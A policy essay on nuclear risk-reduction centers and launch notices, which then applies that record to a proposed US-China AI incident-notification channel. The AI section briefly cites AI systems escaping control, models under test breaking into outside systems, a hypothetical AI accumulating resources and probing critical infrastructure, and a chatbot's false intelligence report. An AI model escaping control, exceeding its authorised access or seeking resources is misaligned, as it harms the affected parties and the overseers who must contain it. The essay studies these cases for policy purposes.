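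The centers would therefore probably have made the alarm less likely, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov are too confident that the centers would have prevented it. If Podvig is right about the danger, the better procedure would have spared Russia an embarrassing false alarm rather than prevented a nuclear war. That benefit is still worth the low cost, especially in a crisis.

### A message on 11 September

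In 1995 a notice sent in advance failed to reach the people who needed it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the same level as in the October 1973 crisis, then used its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to tell Moscow that Russia was not the reason.

Because the military communications link in the Pentagon was down, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through his department's risk reduction center. The message, which no treaty required, informed Moscow of the new alert level and added, "This is not directed at Russia".

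Before the centers opened, critics had objected that Washington and Moscow already had enough ways to communicate. This episode answers that objection, because the extra channel was useful when another one failed. The center also briefly did the kind of crisis work that the negotiators had left out of its formal role. It did so during a terrorist attack, one of the emergencies Nunn and Warner had in mind.

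It is harder to tell whether the message changed anything in Moscow. President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush, and he offered help. But he and his generals could learn of the attacks from television, and the attacks were an obvious explanation for an American alert. No available evidence shows that Russian officers were preparing a response and stopped when they read Armitage's message.

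Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this success with the failure in 1995 to show the value of an agreed channel, but the cases also differed in other ways. In 2001 the sender was the United States, the Russian leadership already knew why American forces were on edge, and relations between the two presidents were good. The Russian radar crew in 1995 had no such context, so it needed a message much more.

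The contrast with October 1973 has more to do with motives than with channels. Washington had working channels then but did not explain its alert, because it wanted to frighten Moscow. In 2001 it wanted to reassure Russia, so it found another route when the usual one failed.

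## Deliberate nuclear threats and the renewed dispute, 2022-2026

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a special state of readiness. Wilfred Wan, in *Wither Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, notes that observers saw no sign of Russia preparing its shorter-range nuclear weapons for use. But Russian officials kept hinting at nuclear war, apparently to discourage Western governments from doing more for Ukraine.

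Washington had done something similar in October 1973, when it raised its alert level to shock Moscow. In both cases, the government making the threat wanted the other side to worry. Notifications can help prevent a missile test from being mistaken for an attack, but they cannot remove a fear that the sender has created on purpose.

### The wrong type of risk

In a May 2022 article for The Hill, *What we got wrong about nuclear risk reduction*, nuclear policy specialist Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that recent efforts had "largely been focused on the wrong type of nuclear risk". She argued that hotlines and the risk reduction centers could help with misperceptions and with accidents such as a strike on the wrong target, but Putin was escalating intentionally. Existing measures also relied on openness and shared norms, and he had shown he was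 willing to defy norms. Williams thought the invasion cast doubt on the sincerity of the January declaration.

She wanted governments to keep pursuing risk reduction because misperceptions and accidents were still possible in Ukraine, and she proposed combining stronger deterrence with new tools. Three years later, Williams and Adamopoulos (2025), in *We Need More Off-Ramps for Nuclear Crises*, urged states to prepare crisis communications and outside mediation before they needed them.

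Williams's criticism is stronger against the 1973 prevention agreement than against the 1971 accidents agreement or the 1988 launch agreement. The 1973 agreement includes a promise to refrain from threats, including threats against other countries. It was still in force in 2020, and the invasion is very hard to reconcile with it. The other two agreements contain no such promise, so Russia's threats do not show that they failed.

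Deliberate and inadvertent risks are also connected, because a leader who raises tension on purpose makes any false alarm more dangerous. American officials seem to have understood this. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that after Putin's order, Washington did not change its own nuclear alert level and postponed a missile test. It could have announced the test through its center as usual, so officials may have doubted that a notice would be reassuring enough at that moment.

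But a government that uses nuclear threats also has a reason to resist measures that would make everyone feel safer. Sokov, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reimagining Risk Reduction*, a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, that serious new measures could make Russia's threats less credible, so they expected little progress while the war continued. On this view, Moscow wants to prevent the misunderstandings that could hurt Russia but keep the uncertainty that restrains the West.

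### Measures in place of cuts

Disarmament advocates have a different complaint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries have given up nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. The advocates suspect that these powers offer safety measures because they do not intend to keep that promise.

Some nuclear powers had shown interest in reporting more about their arsenals. Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), writing in WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026), found it hard not to see this as "a disingenuous way to distract from their failure to disarm". Acheson was referring to reports on arsenals, not launch notices. WILPF accepts that states could propose specific risk-reduction measures, but insists that these "do not substitute for nuclear disarmament".

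Few governments openly disagree with that principle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has taken the same position, and Britain, a nuclear power, joined a statement, read by Switzerland, that risk reduction complements disarmament but does not replace it. The dispute is about what governments do. Maren Vieluf, writing for the European Leadership Network, says that their actions don't match their words and that they misuse risk reduction to keep deterrence credible. Wan reports that many non-nuclear states fear the concept could delay disarmament indefinitely, because it implies that some level of nuclear risk is acceptable.

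The proposals give some support to the suspicion. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that proposals for hotlines, data exchanges and risk reduction centers came mainly from the five nuclear powers and some non-nuclear states. The non-nuclear states also proposed taking weapons off high alert, which would require the nuclear powers to change how they operate their forces.

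In *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction*, Pelopidas and Egeland (2024) object more to the general idea of risk reduction than to its tools. In their OUPblog summary, *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, they point out that people have used the language of risk reduction to call for deep cuts, but also for new weapons and a return to nuclear testing. Calculation cannot settle the argument because nobody can measure the risk reliably. They accept that hotlines and similar measures may be worthwhile, and advise supporters to promote them directly.

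Risk-reduction measures displaced disarmament only if governments would have cut more weapons without these measures to offer. The Cold War record gives little sign of this, since the superpowers signed treaties limiting or eliminating weapons within months of both the 1971 accidents agreement and the centers agreement. The claim of displacement also fits Russia and China poorly today. Sokov and colleagues report that both have resisted further technical steps on risk reduction, so they are hardly offering these steps in place of cuts. The claim fits the United States and its nuclear-armed allies better, because they promote such measures while modernizing their arsenals, but it is unclear whether they would otherwise disarm.

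The advocates' worry resembles Richard Perle's fear of lulling, but from the opposite political side. They think that reassured governments and publics will stop demanding disarmament. The 2026 NPT review conference shows why they worry. Like the previous one, it ended without an agreed document, yet the Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) reports growing support for crisis communication tools. The institute is promoting its own tool of this kind, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

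### What the defenders concede

Gottemoeller and Zhukov reply to critics like Williams that the centers cannot handle Russia's deliberate threats because they were not designed to. They argue that clear routine messages matter more when relations are bad, since a misread movement of forces could then start a crisis. They also think that the notices sent during the first year of the war helped clear up possible misunderstandings about strategic forces. This is more a reasonable expectation than a finding, because they do not identify a misunderstanding that a notice corrected.

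Sokov and colleagues concede that risk reduction does not lower the probability of an intentional war, and that launch notices have become "marginal to the likely escalation scenarios". Cold War planners feared a massive surprise attack with ballistic missiles, but a war between Russia and NATO would now more likely begin with a limited clash and grow. Both sides would use long-range cruise missiles in such a clash, and these require no launch notice. Sokov and colleagues want to extend notices to ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 300 kilometers or more, and to connect all five recognized nuclear powers in one network.

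They also stress that channels are useless if governments won't use them, and recent events support them:

- After the invasion, Russia's Defense Ministry refused calls from the Pentagon for several months, although it accepted a working-level line with American commanders in Europe.
- In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan. The two countries had several hotlines, but India did not use them to alert Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only two days later.
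- In July 2024 the Russian defense minister, Andrey Belousov, called his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, about a secret Ukrainian operation. Moscow believed that Washington had approved it and that it could lead to a direct confrontation. Austin said the United States had not known of the plan.

The Belousov call is the best example here of a message that might have mattered, because the Russians checked a specific suspicion before acting on it. It also dealt with the old problem of a third country drawing the superpowers into a fight. But the ministers spoke by telephone rather than through the centers, and it is unclear what Russia would have done without an answer.

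Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) are more positive about launch notices. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a Pacific Forum paper, they call the notices one of the most important tools for risk reduction and a "vital" guardrail. They present the 1988 launch agreement, which has had no reported disruption since it took effect, as proof that a technical measure can survive extreme political tension. Miles Pomper and David Santoro helped write both this paper and the Vienna report that called the notices marginal. Both judgments can hold, because notices can work well against one danger, a test mistaken for an attack, even if a war is now more likely to start in another way. But it is hard to justify the word "vital" by the agreement's durability alone.

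### The traffic before and after the invasion

Message counts from the American center allow a rough test of whether the war disrupted the exchange. The center's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov these figures for notices under the 2010 New START treaty.

| Year | Received from Russia | Sent to Russia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 | 2,207 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 | 2,420 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 | 2,368 |
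| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 | 2,120 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 | 1,704 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 | 2,073 |

In 2022 Russia sent slightly more notices than in 2019, while the United States sent about a fifth fewer. The total was about an eighth lower than in 2019 but well above the 2021 total, so the invasion of Ukraine evidently did not stop officials in either country from reporting on their nuclear forces.

The message counts are a weaker measure of goodwill, because a rise could mean that Russia moved more missiles rather than that it became more open. Traffic closely follows treaty obligations. In 2019, the American center handled 1,004 messages under the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. The United States withdrew in 2020, and the center recorded no Open Skies messages in 2021 or 2022, although its equipment worked as well as before.

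There is also little sign that Washington and Moscow used the centers to manage the crisis over Ukraine. The American center logged 12 service and miscellaneous messages in 2022, compared with 13 in 2019. Most were probably about maintenance, and the count may include messages exchanged with other countries. According to Sokov and colleagues, Washington did not turn to the center when Moscow refused the Pentagon's calls, and they have little doubt that doing so would have failed too. A written message would have arrived, but Moscow could have ignored it.

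### What survived New START

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending notices under it. It made its return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine's defense. The United States kept sending its own notices until June, hoping that Russia would resume. Both governments said they would continue to announce launches under the 1988 agreement, and operators still tested the link between the centers several times a day.

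In November 2024 the United States notified Russia of a Minuteman missile test. A few weeks later Russia gave notice before firing an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Sokov and colleagues report that both notices went through the centers. The 1988 agreement does not cover intermediate-range missiles, so Russia apparently did more than the agreement required.

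New START expired on 5 February 2026. The 1988 launch agreement and the 1989 agreement on strategic exercises do not depend on it and remained in force. On the day New START expired, the American military command in Europe announced that the United States and Russia had agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended in 2021.

In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues concluded that launch notices had continued since the expiry, on the grounds that neither side had accused the other of stopping. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. Each country can detect the other's launches, and both have complained publicly about breaches of other agreements, so a missing notice would probably have caused a protest. But most information about compliance is confidential, and a government that wanted to protect the new military dialogue might have kept quiet.

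### What persistence shows

Russia and the United States kept exchanging launch notices while they dismantled the rest of the system, which is evidence that they value the notices. In 2023 Russia was looking for ways to put pressure on the United States and could have stopped these notices along with the others. The United States also kept them when it retaliated. Both probably acted out of self-interest, because a country that tests a missile does not want its rival to mistake the test for an attack, however bad relations are. Russia may also have wanted to appear responsible while it was making nuclear threats.

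The notices also do not require either country to change its forces or doctrine, and each can withdraw. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to a more demanding project, a joint center in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data on missile launches around the clock. The center could have helped with false alarms like the one Petrov faced, since each side could have compared its readings with the other's. But the talks stalled in 2001 over missile defense, funding, liability and taxes, and the two governments eventually gave up.

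Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last. But if the least demanding measures survive because they demand so little, their survival is poor evidence that they are effective. The launch notices could have lasted just as long whether they had prevented a war or only spared radar crews a few anxious minutes. The record since 2022 therefore suggests that both governments consider the notices worth the very small effort they require. Evidence that the notices lower the risk of war has to come from particular launches, such as that of the Norwegian rocket that alarmed Russian radar crews in 1995.

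The Oreshnik launch is the best recent case. Russia favors missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the other side cannot tell which kind is coming. Without a notice, American officers would have had only minutes to work out the target and purpose of an unfamiliar missile launched from Russia during a war. The notice probably made a dangerous misreading less likely, though it did not protect the people of Dnipro and there is no public evidence that it changed anyone's decision.

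The notice may also have made the strike safer for Russia to carry out. According to Sokov and colleagues, Chinese officials raise a similar objection to American proposals, calling such guardrails "conflict enablers" because a country that feels protected from accidental escalation may act more aggressively. China has its own reasons to prefer secrecy, and there is no evidence that Putin would have held back the missile if he had been unable to announce it. But if the objection is even partly right, a notice could make each launch safer while encouraging governments to take more risks.

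## What the record implies for AI incident-notification pacts, 2024-2026

In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents, something like the arrangements Washington and Moscow made for nuclear weapons. They have not published its terms, and neither government appears to have announced that it is operating, so negotiators can still learn from the nuclear agreements.

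### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

U.S. and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, as Ruhl (2024) recounts in the Lawfare article *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the two governments on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also promised talks on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

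On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

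Six days later both governments announced an agreement. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed the channel in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and said the next round of talks would be in November. The two sides also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

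Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. That is a rule of conduct, more like the incidents-at-sea agreement than a duty to notify. It is unclear whether the November round of AI talks took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The leaders plan to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

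The hardest terms were still open in the autumn. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, called the channel a concept and said the two sides had not settled who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, listed further questions: which events to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if a government does not comply. The 1971 accidents agreement also left open who judges the risk.

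The two governments are roughly where Reagan and Gorbachev were in November 1985, when they agreed to explore the idea of risk reduction centers. U.S. and Soviet negotiators then took almost eighteen months to settle the terms.

### Three proposals

Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, calls for an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modeled on the 1971 agreement. In one of his scenarios, an American autonomous military system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and Washington wants the Chinese military to know that the system's actions are unintended. In another, Beijing learns that an AI system in a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing may then have only minutes to work together. The first scenario calls for something like ATOM 666, the coded message for an incident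 in which the receiver might misread the sender's actions. The second is a new version of the third-party problem that Soviet negotiators raised in 1970.

Ruhl also suggests advance notice of major training runs for new AI models and of new AI-enabled military systems. He compares this to the launch notices in the 1971 agreement, but the comparison is weak. Notice of a missile test can keep radar crews from mistaking it for an attack. Nobody could mistake a training run for an attack, so notice of one would prevent no immediate misreading, and it would tell a competitor when to expect a stronger model. When Ruhl wrote, a 2023 executive order required American companies to report such runs to the US government. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

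A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, puts more weight on regular meetings. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. A coordinating group would oversee military and civilian subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. The two sides would first agree on definitions, then on notification procedures, and would review incidents afterward. The closest Cold War precedent is the yearly naval reviews under the incidents-at-sea agreement.

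Elmgren and Koh give the most detail about who would handle a message. They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side because it already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with major American developers to test models before release, would supply the expertise. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's leading AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because military channels are especially likely to close during a political quarrel.

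| | AI Incidents Measures Agreement | Risk and incident dialogue | Notification channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unexpected behavior by a military or civilian AI system; also planned training runs and military deployments | For the two sides to define | Sudden malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Sender and receiver | The two governments, over a new or existing hotline | For the two sides to settle, with separate military and civilian subgroups | State Department with CAISI; Chinese foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration |
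| Content | That an action was unintended, or advance notice of a planned one | Incident notices, plus routine information on risks and domestic rules | Technical facts on a shared template, without intelligence or accusations |
| Follow-up | Not specified | Consultation and review | Regular non-emergency exchanges; a separate tier for incident response |

Elmgren and Koh would make every notice voluntary. The nuclear record suggests that, for accident reports, this is less of a weakness than it may sound. The United States did not report its 1979 false alarm, although it had signed an agreement on such notices. The Soviet Union did report the K-219 fire, which the agreement probably did not require. In both cases, the government's motives seem to have mattered more than the agreement's wording.

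The number of routine notices, by contrast, rose and fell with treaty obligations. That is a problem for this proposal, since Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges to keep the channel working. If those exchanges are voluntary too, busy or resentful officials can let them lapse, and the staff will be out of practice when an emergency comes.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In 1971 each government controlled the weapons and radars it promised to report on. But private companies build and run many of the most advanced AI models, so a company will often learn of an incident before any official does. The company must then admit the incident to its government before that government can admit it to its rival. Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has a mature domestic reporting system, though they argue that waiting for one could take too long.

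AI incidents are also harder to define. Cold War officials could disagree about whether an alarm created a risk of war, but they knew what a missile was. Huxiu cites a Stanford count of 362 AI safety incidents in 2025 and a count by CLTR, a British research group, of 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026 alone. If governments reported every case in CLTR's count, they would send about ten notices a day. Even two a week, roughly the rate of possible missile threats in 1979 and 1980, would probably have been too many.

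Attribution is harder too. A missile launched from Wyoming is American, but an AI agent that attacks a company may be running on rented servers in a third country. If its developer has released the model for anyone to download, identifying the model does not identify the user. The victim may be unable to tell a criminal from a foreign spy agency or a test that went wrong. A message such as "this was ours, and we did not intend it" could therefore be very informative. Elmgren and Koh keep attribution out of their channel, presumably to avoid accusations, but they would need to let a sender identify its own system.

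AI incidents vary in speed far more than missiles did. Malicious software can spread across networks faster than officials can write a notice, but a stolen model may take weeks to cause harm, and a break-in can go unnoticed for days. A pact could do little about the fastest incidents and would be most useful for those that unfold over hours or weeks, when a government has time to warn its companies.

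A truthful notice may also give away more. To explain how a model broke into a system, the sender may have to reveal what the model can do and which software flaw it used, and the receiver's hackers could exploit that flaw if nobody has fixed it. Elmgren and Koh also want quick notice when non-state actors steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rival's intelligence service would learn from such a notice that there is a copy to look for. American officials would probably hesitate to send one to Beijing, since US agencies had, less than two weeks before Bessent made his proposal, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models.

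AI notices have one advantage over nuclear ones because the receiver can usually act on them. After a nuclear false alarm, the best response was to do nothing. Officials who learn of a break-in can disconnect the affected machines, reset passwords, search other networks for the same pattern and warn companies that use the same software. They can also check the notice against the victim's records, so they need not rely entirely on the sender's word.

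### A false report about a Chinese ship

Errors in military AI more closely resemble the Cold War alarms. Huxiu, citing a September 2026 CNN report, describes how a US special operations analyst used an AI chatbot that spring, during the conflict with Iran, and it wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

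The account is secondhand and rests on four unnamed sources. If it is accurate, a notification pact would probably not have helped before the senior analyst stepped in, because the Americans thought their intelligence was good and did not know they had an AI incident. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but Beijing would have denied the charge whether or not it was true. As in 1979, an internal check ended the danger, and the other government could read about it in the news.

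A notice would have been more useful if the troops had boarded the ship. Washington could then have quickly told Beijing that it had acted on a machine's mistake, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe the explanation.

Huxiu suggests that the episode led to the new channel, because CNN published its story two days before Bessent and He met. The evidence is weak. Neither government has linked the episode to the channel, and they had been discussing an AI dialogue since at least May.

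### Unanswered calls

A channel is useful only if someone answers it, and China has repeatedly left American calls unanswered. Elmgren and Koh report that nobody answered when Washington called on the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The two militaries added a telephone link in 2008, but China left it unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in 2023. The link is also slow, because a call requires 48 hours' notice.

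In these cases Beijing was angry or embarrassed and stayed silent to show its displeasure. An AI incident that harmed China could easily produce the same reaction. Moscow also refused the Pentagon's calls for months in 2022.

The military link between the United States and China has at least one reported success. According to Ruhl, American officials learned in 2020 that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly used the link to reassure his counterpart that no attack was coming. The Chinese side may have found it easier to take the call because the two countries had no fresh incident to quarrel about.

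A written notice can work without a reply. If an American center sends technical details about a break-in, Chinese specialists can use them even while their leaders refuse to speak to Washington. This is the best reason to copy the risk reduction centers rather than the telephone links. Russia and the United States have kept exchanging launch notices through their centers despite the war in Ukraine.

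Regular meetings offer less protection than Godek and Elmgren suggest. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it stays narrow and both find it useful. But China canceled the maritime meetings they use as their model, along with other talks, in retaliation for Pelosi's visit. The meetings resumed in 2024, after a long gap when relations were at their worst.

### A break-in across the border

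In 2026, AI models undergoing tests broke into real outside systems, and the models' developers disclosed the break-ins. If an American company were testing a model's hacking skills and the model got into the servers of a company in China, a notice would have to pass through eight steps.

1. **Someone discovers the break-in.** The testers may find it in their records, perhaps days later. They could also miss it if they assume that every system the model attacked was part of the exercise.
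2. **The company works out who the victim is.** The servers may be in Singapore and belong to a firm in Shanghai, so the testers might never realize that China is involved.
3. **The company tells the US government.** Its lawyers may object, because unauthorized access can be a crime. It may prefer to contact the victim privately.
4. **Officials decide whether the incident qualifies.** Under Elmgren and Koh's definition it probably does not, unless the break-in endangers life or property on a scale that needs an urgent response. Under Bessent's national security test, a break-in at a toy maker would not count but one at a power company might.
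5. **They write and send the notice.** It should give the time, the machines involved and what the model did there, and confirm that the test has stopped. Intelligence officials may remove the technical details that the victim needs most.
6. **The notice reaches the victim.** The Chinese foreign ministry has to pass it to the Cyberspace Administration, which has to find the right people at the company. Norway's 1995 rocket notice failed at this step.
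7. **The Chinese side believes it.** Engineers can check the times and addresses. They cannot check the intention, and a spy agency caught inside a Chinese network might also blame a runaway test.
8. **They respond to the facts.** The company closes the hole and looks for further damage. If Beijing instead publicizes the notice as a confession of American hacking, Washington is unlikely to send another.

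Under the same illustrative assumptions that gave the six steps of a nuclear notice a 53% chance of working, this longer chain would have a 43% chance. The real chances are unknown. The third and fourth steps look weakest, because at those steps people with reasons to stay silent have a respectable excuse.

Speed matters less than it did for missile alarms. An AI incident notice would still be useful a day later, so officials could check the facts and translate it carefully before sending it.

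In the real cases, the developers published their own accounts, so Beijing could learn about the break-in from the company's website, just as Brezhnev learned of the 1979 alarm from press reports. A private government notice could arrive earlier and include details that would be dangerous to publish. The American government could also use it to state that it had not ordered the intrusion, an assurance a company cannot credibly give on its government's behalf.

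### Why a seldom-used pact could be worth having

Elmgren and Koh call a voluntary channel one of the cheapest tools available to either government. If, for illustration, the channel cost $20 million a year and a good notice could prevent a $20 billion disaster, it would pay for itself by preventing one such disaster every thousand years. Nobody knows whether it would prevent disasters that often, but a pact could go unused for decades and still be worth the money.

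A notification channel also takes time to build. The two governments need to find the right offices, agree on terms and test the connection, and they could hardly do this while accusing each other of an attack. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The American message to Moscow on 11 September 2001 supports their argument, since it went through a center that had been open and staffed for thirteen years.

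Small notices could be useful in themselves, even without a crisis or much trust. The Chinese commentary account points out that without reports there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. Nuclear officers had decades to study their false alarms, but AI models change within months. A government that hears how a rival's model escaped a test could check its own developers' tests for the same fault.

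The United States and China also share some weaknesses. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity but expect mistrust and competition to limit it. If a criminal group used AI to attack hospitals in both countries, neither government would lose much by telling the other what it had found.

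### Why it could be mostly show

The September agreement resembles a political signal in several ways. The two leaders announced it during a state visit, alongside tariff cuts and coal purchases, without saying what either side would have to report. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump said the same month he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

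China also has political uses for the channel. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman presented talks on AI as part of building a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and equality. Soviet leaders valued the 1973 prevention agreement partly for a similar reason, and it did little in the crisis that October.

The channel also depends on a fragile improvement in relations. Washington tightened restrictions on AI chips the week of the Shenzhen summit, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought this and other disputes could test the détente. In November Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said hackers were using them in attacks. An official who holds that view may read a notice about a runaway Chinese model as an excuse.

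The channel could still be useful. Summit announcements usually come before the details, and the 1985 promise to explore risk reduction centers was just as vague.

Richard Perle's argument about lulling concerned voters and defense spending. With AI, the worry is that governments will point to a channel for reporting accidents instead of requiring developers to prevent them. A notification pact is used only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

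The channel can displace stricter rules, though, only if governments would want those rules without it. Trump's reluctance about guardrails suggests that he does not need the channel as an excuse to avoid them. The danger may be greater inside companies, although so far it is only a possibility. Testers might take fewer precautions if they expect diplomats to smooth over a break-in, much as Chinese officials fear that guardrails encourage the United States to take risks.

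### Terms that the nuclear record supports

The most successful notices, those under the 1988 launch agreement, leave officials little to decide because they cover every long-range missile test. An AI pact could have a similar rule for some incidents, such as any case in which a government learns that a model under test entered a system in the other country without permission, however little damage it did. This rule would cover the worked example, which both a national security standard and an "urgent response" standard could miss. Governments would also have to report some trivial cases, but probably few enough to manage.

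Such a rule would have little effect unless companies had to tell their own governments about incidents first. Each country could impose that duty by itself, without revealing anything to the other. That duty would be more valuable than a faster link between capitals, because officials cannot report incidents they have not heard about.

Giving technical staff standing permission to send a short first notice, like the permission for the nuclear centers' notices, would also help. Staff could limit the notice to what happened and where, and leave explanations and apologies to diplomats. The governments could also agree on a format for reporting incidents that are already over, since the six ATOM messages had none.

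A yearly review would let each side list incidents it had detected but the other had not reported. The US and Soviet navies did something like this even when relations were bad. The review would not reveal every unreported incident, since many AI incidents leave no trace outside the company responsible, but it would give each side more to lose by staying silent about incidents the victim had noticed.

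Washington and Beijing may both resist mandatory reports, Washington because they could reveal what its best models can do and Beijing because it prefers secrecy about its own. If they settle for a voluntary channel, the most informative early sign will be whether either government uses it to report an embarrassing incident that the other has not discovered.
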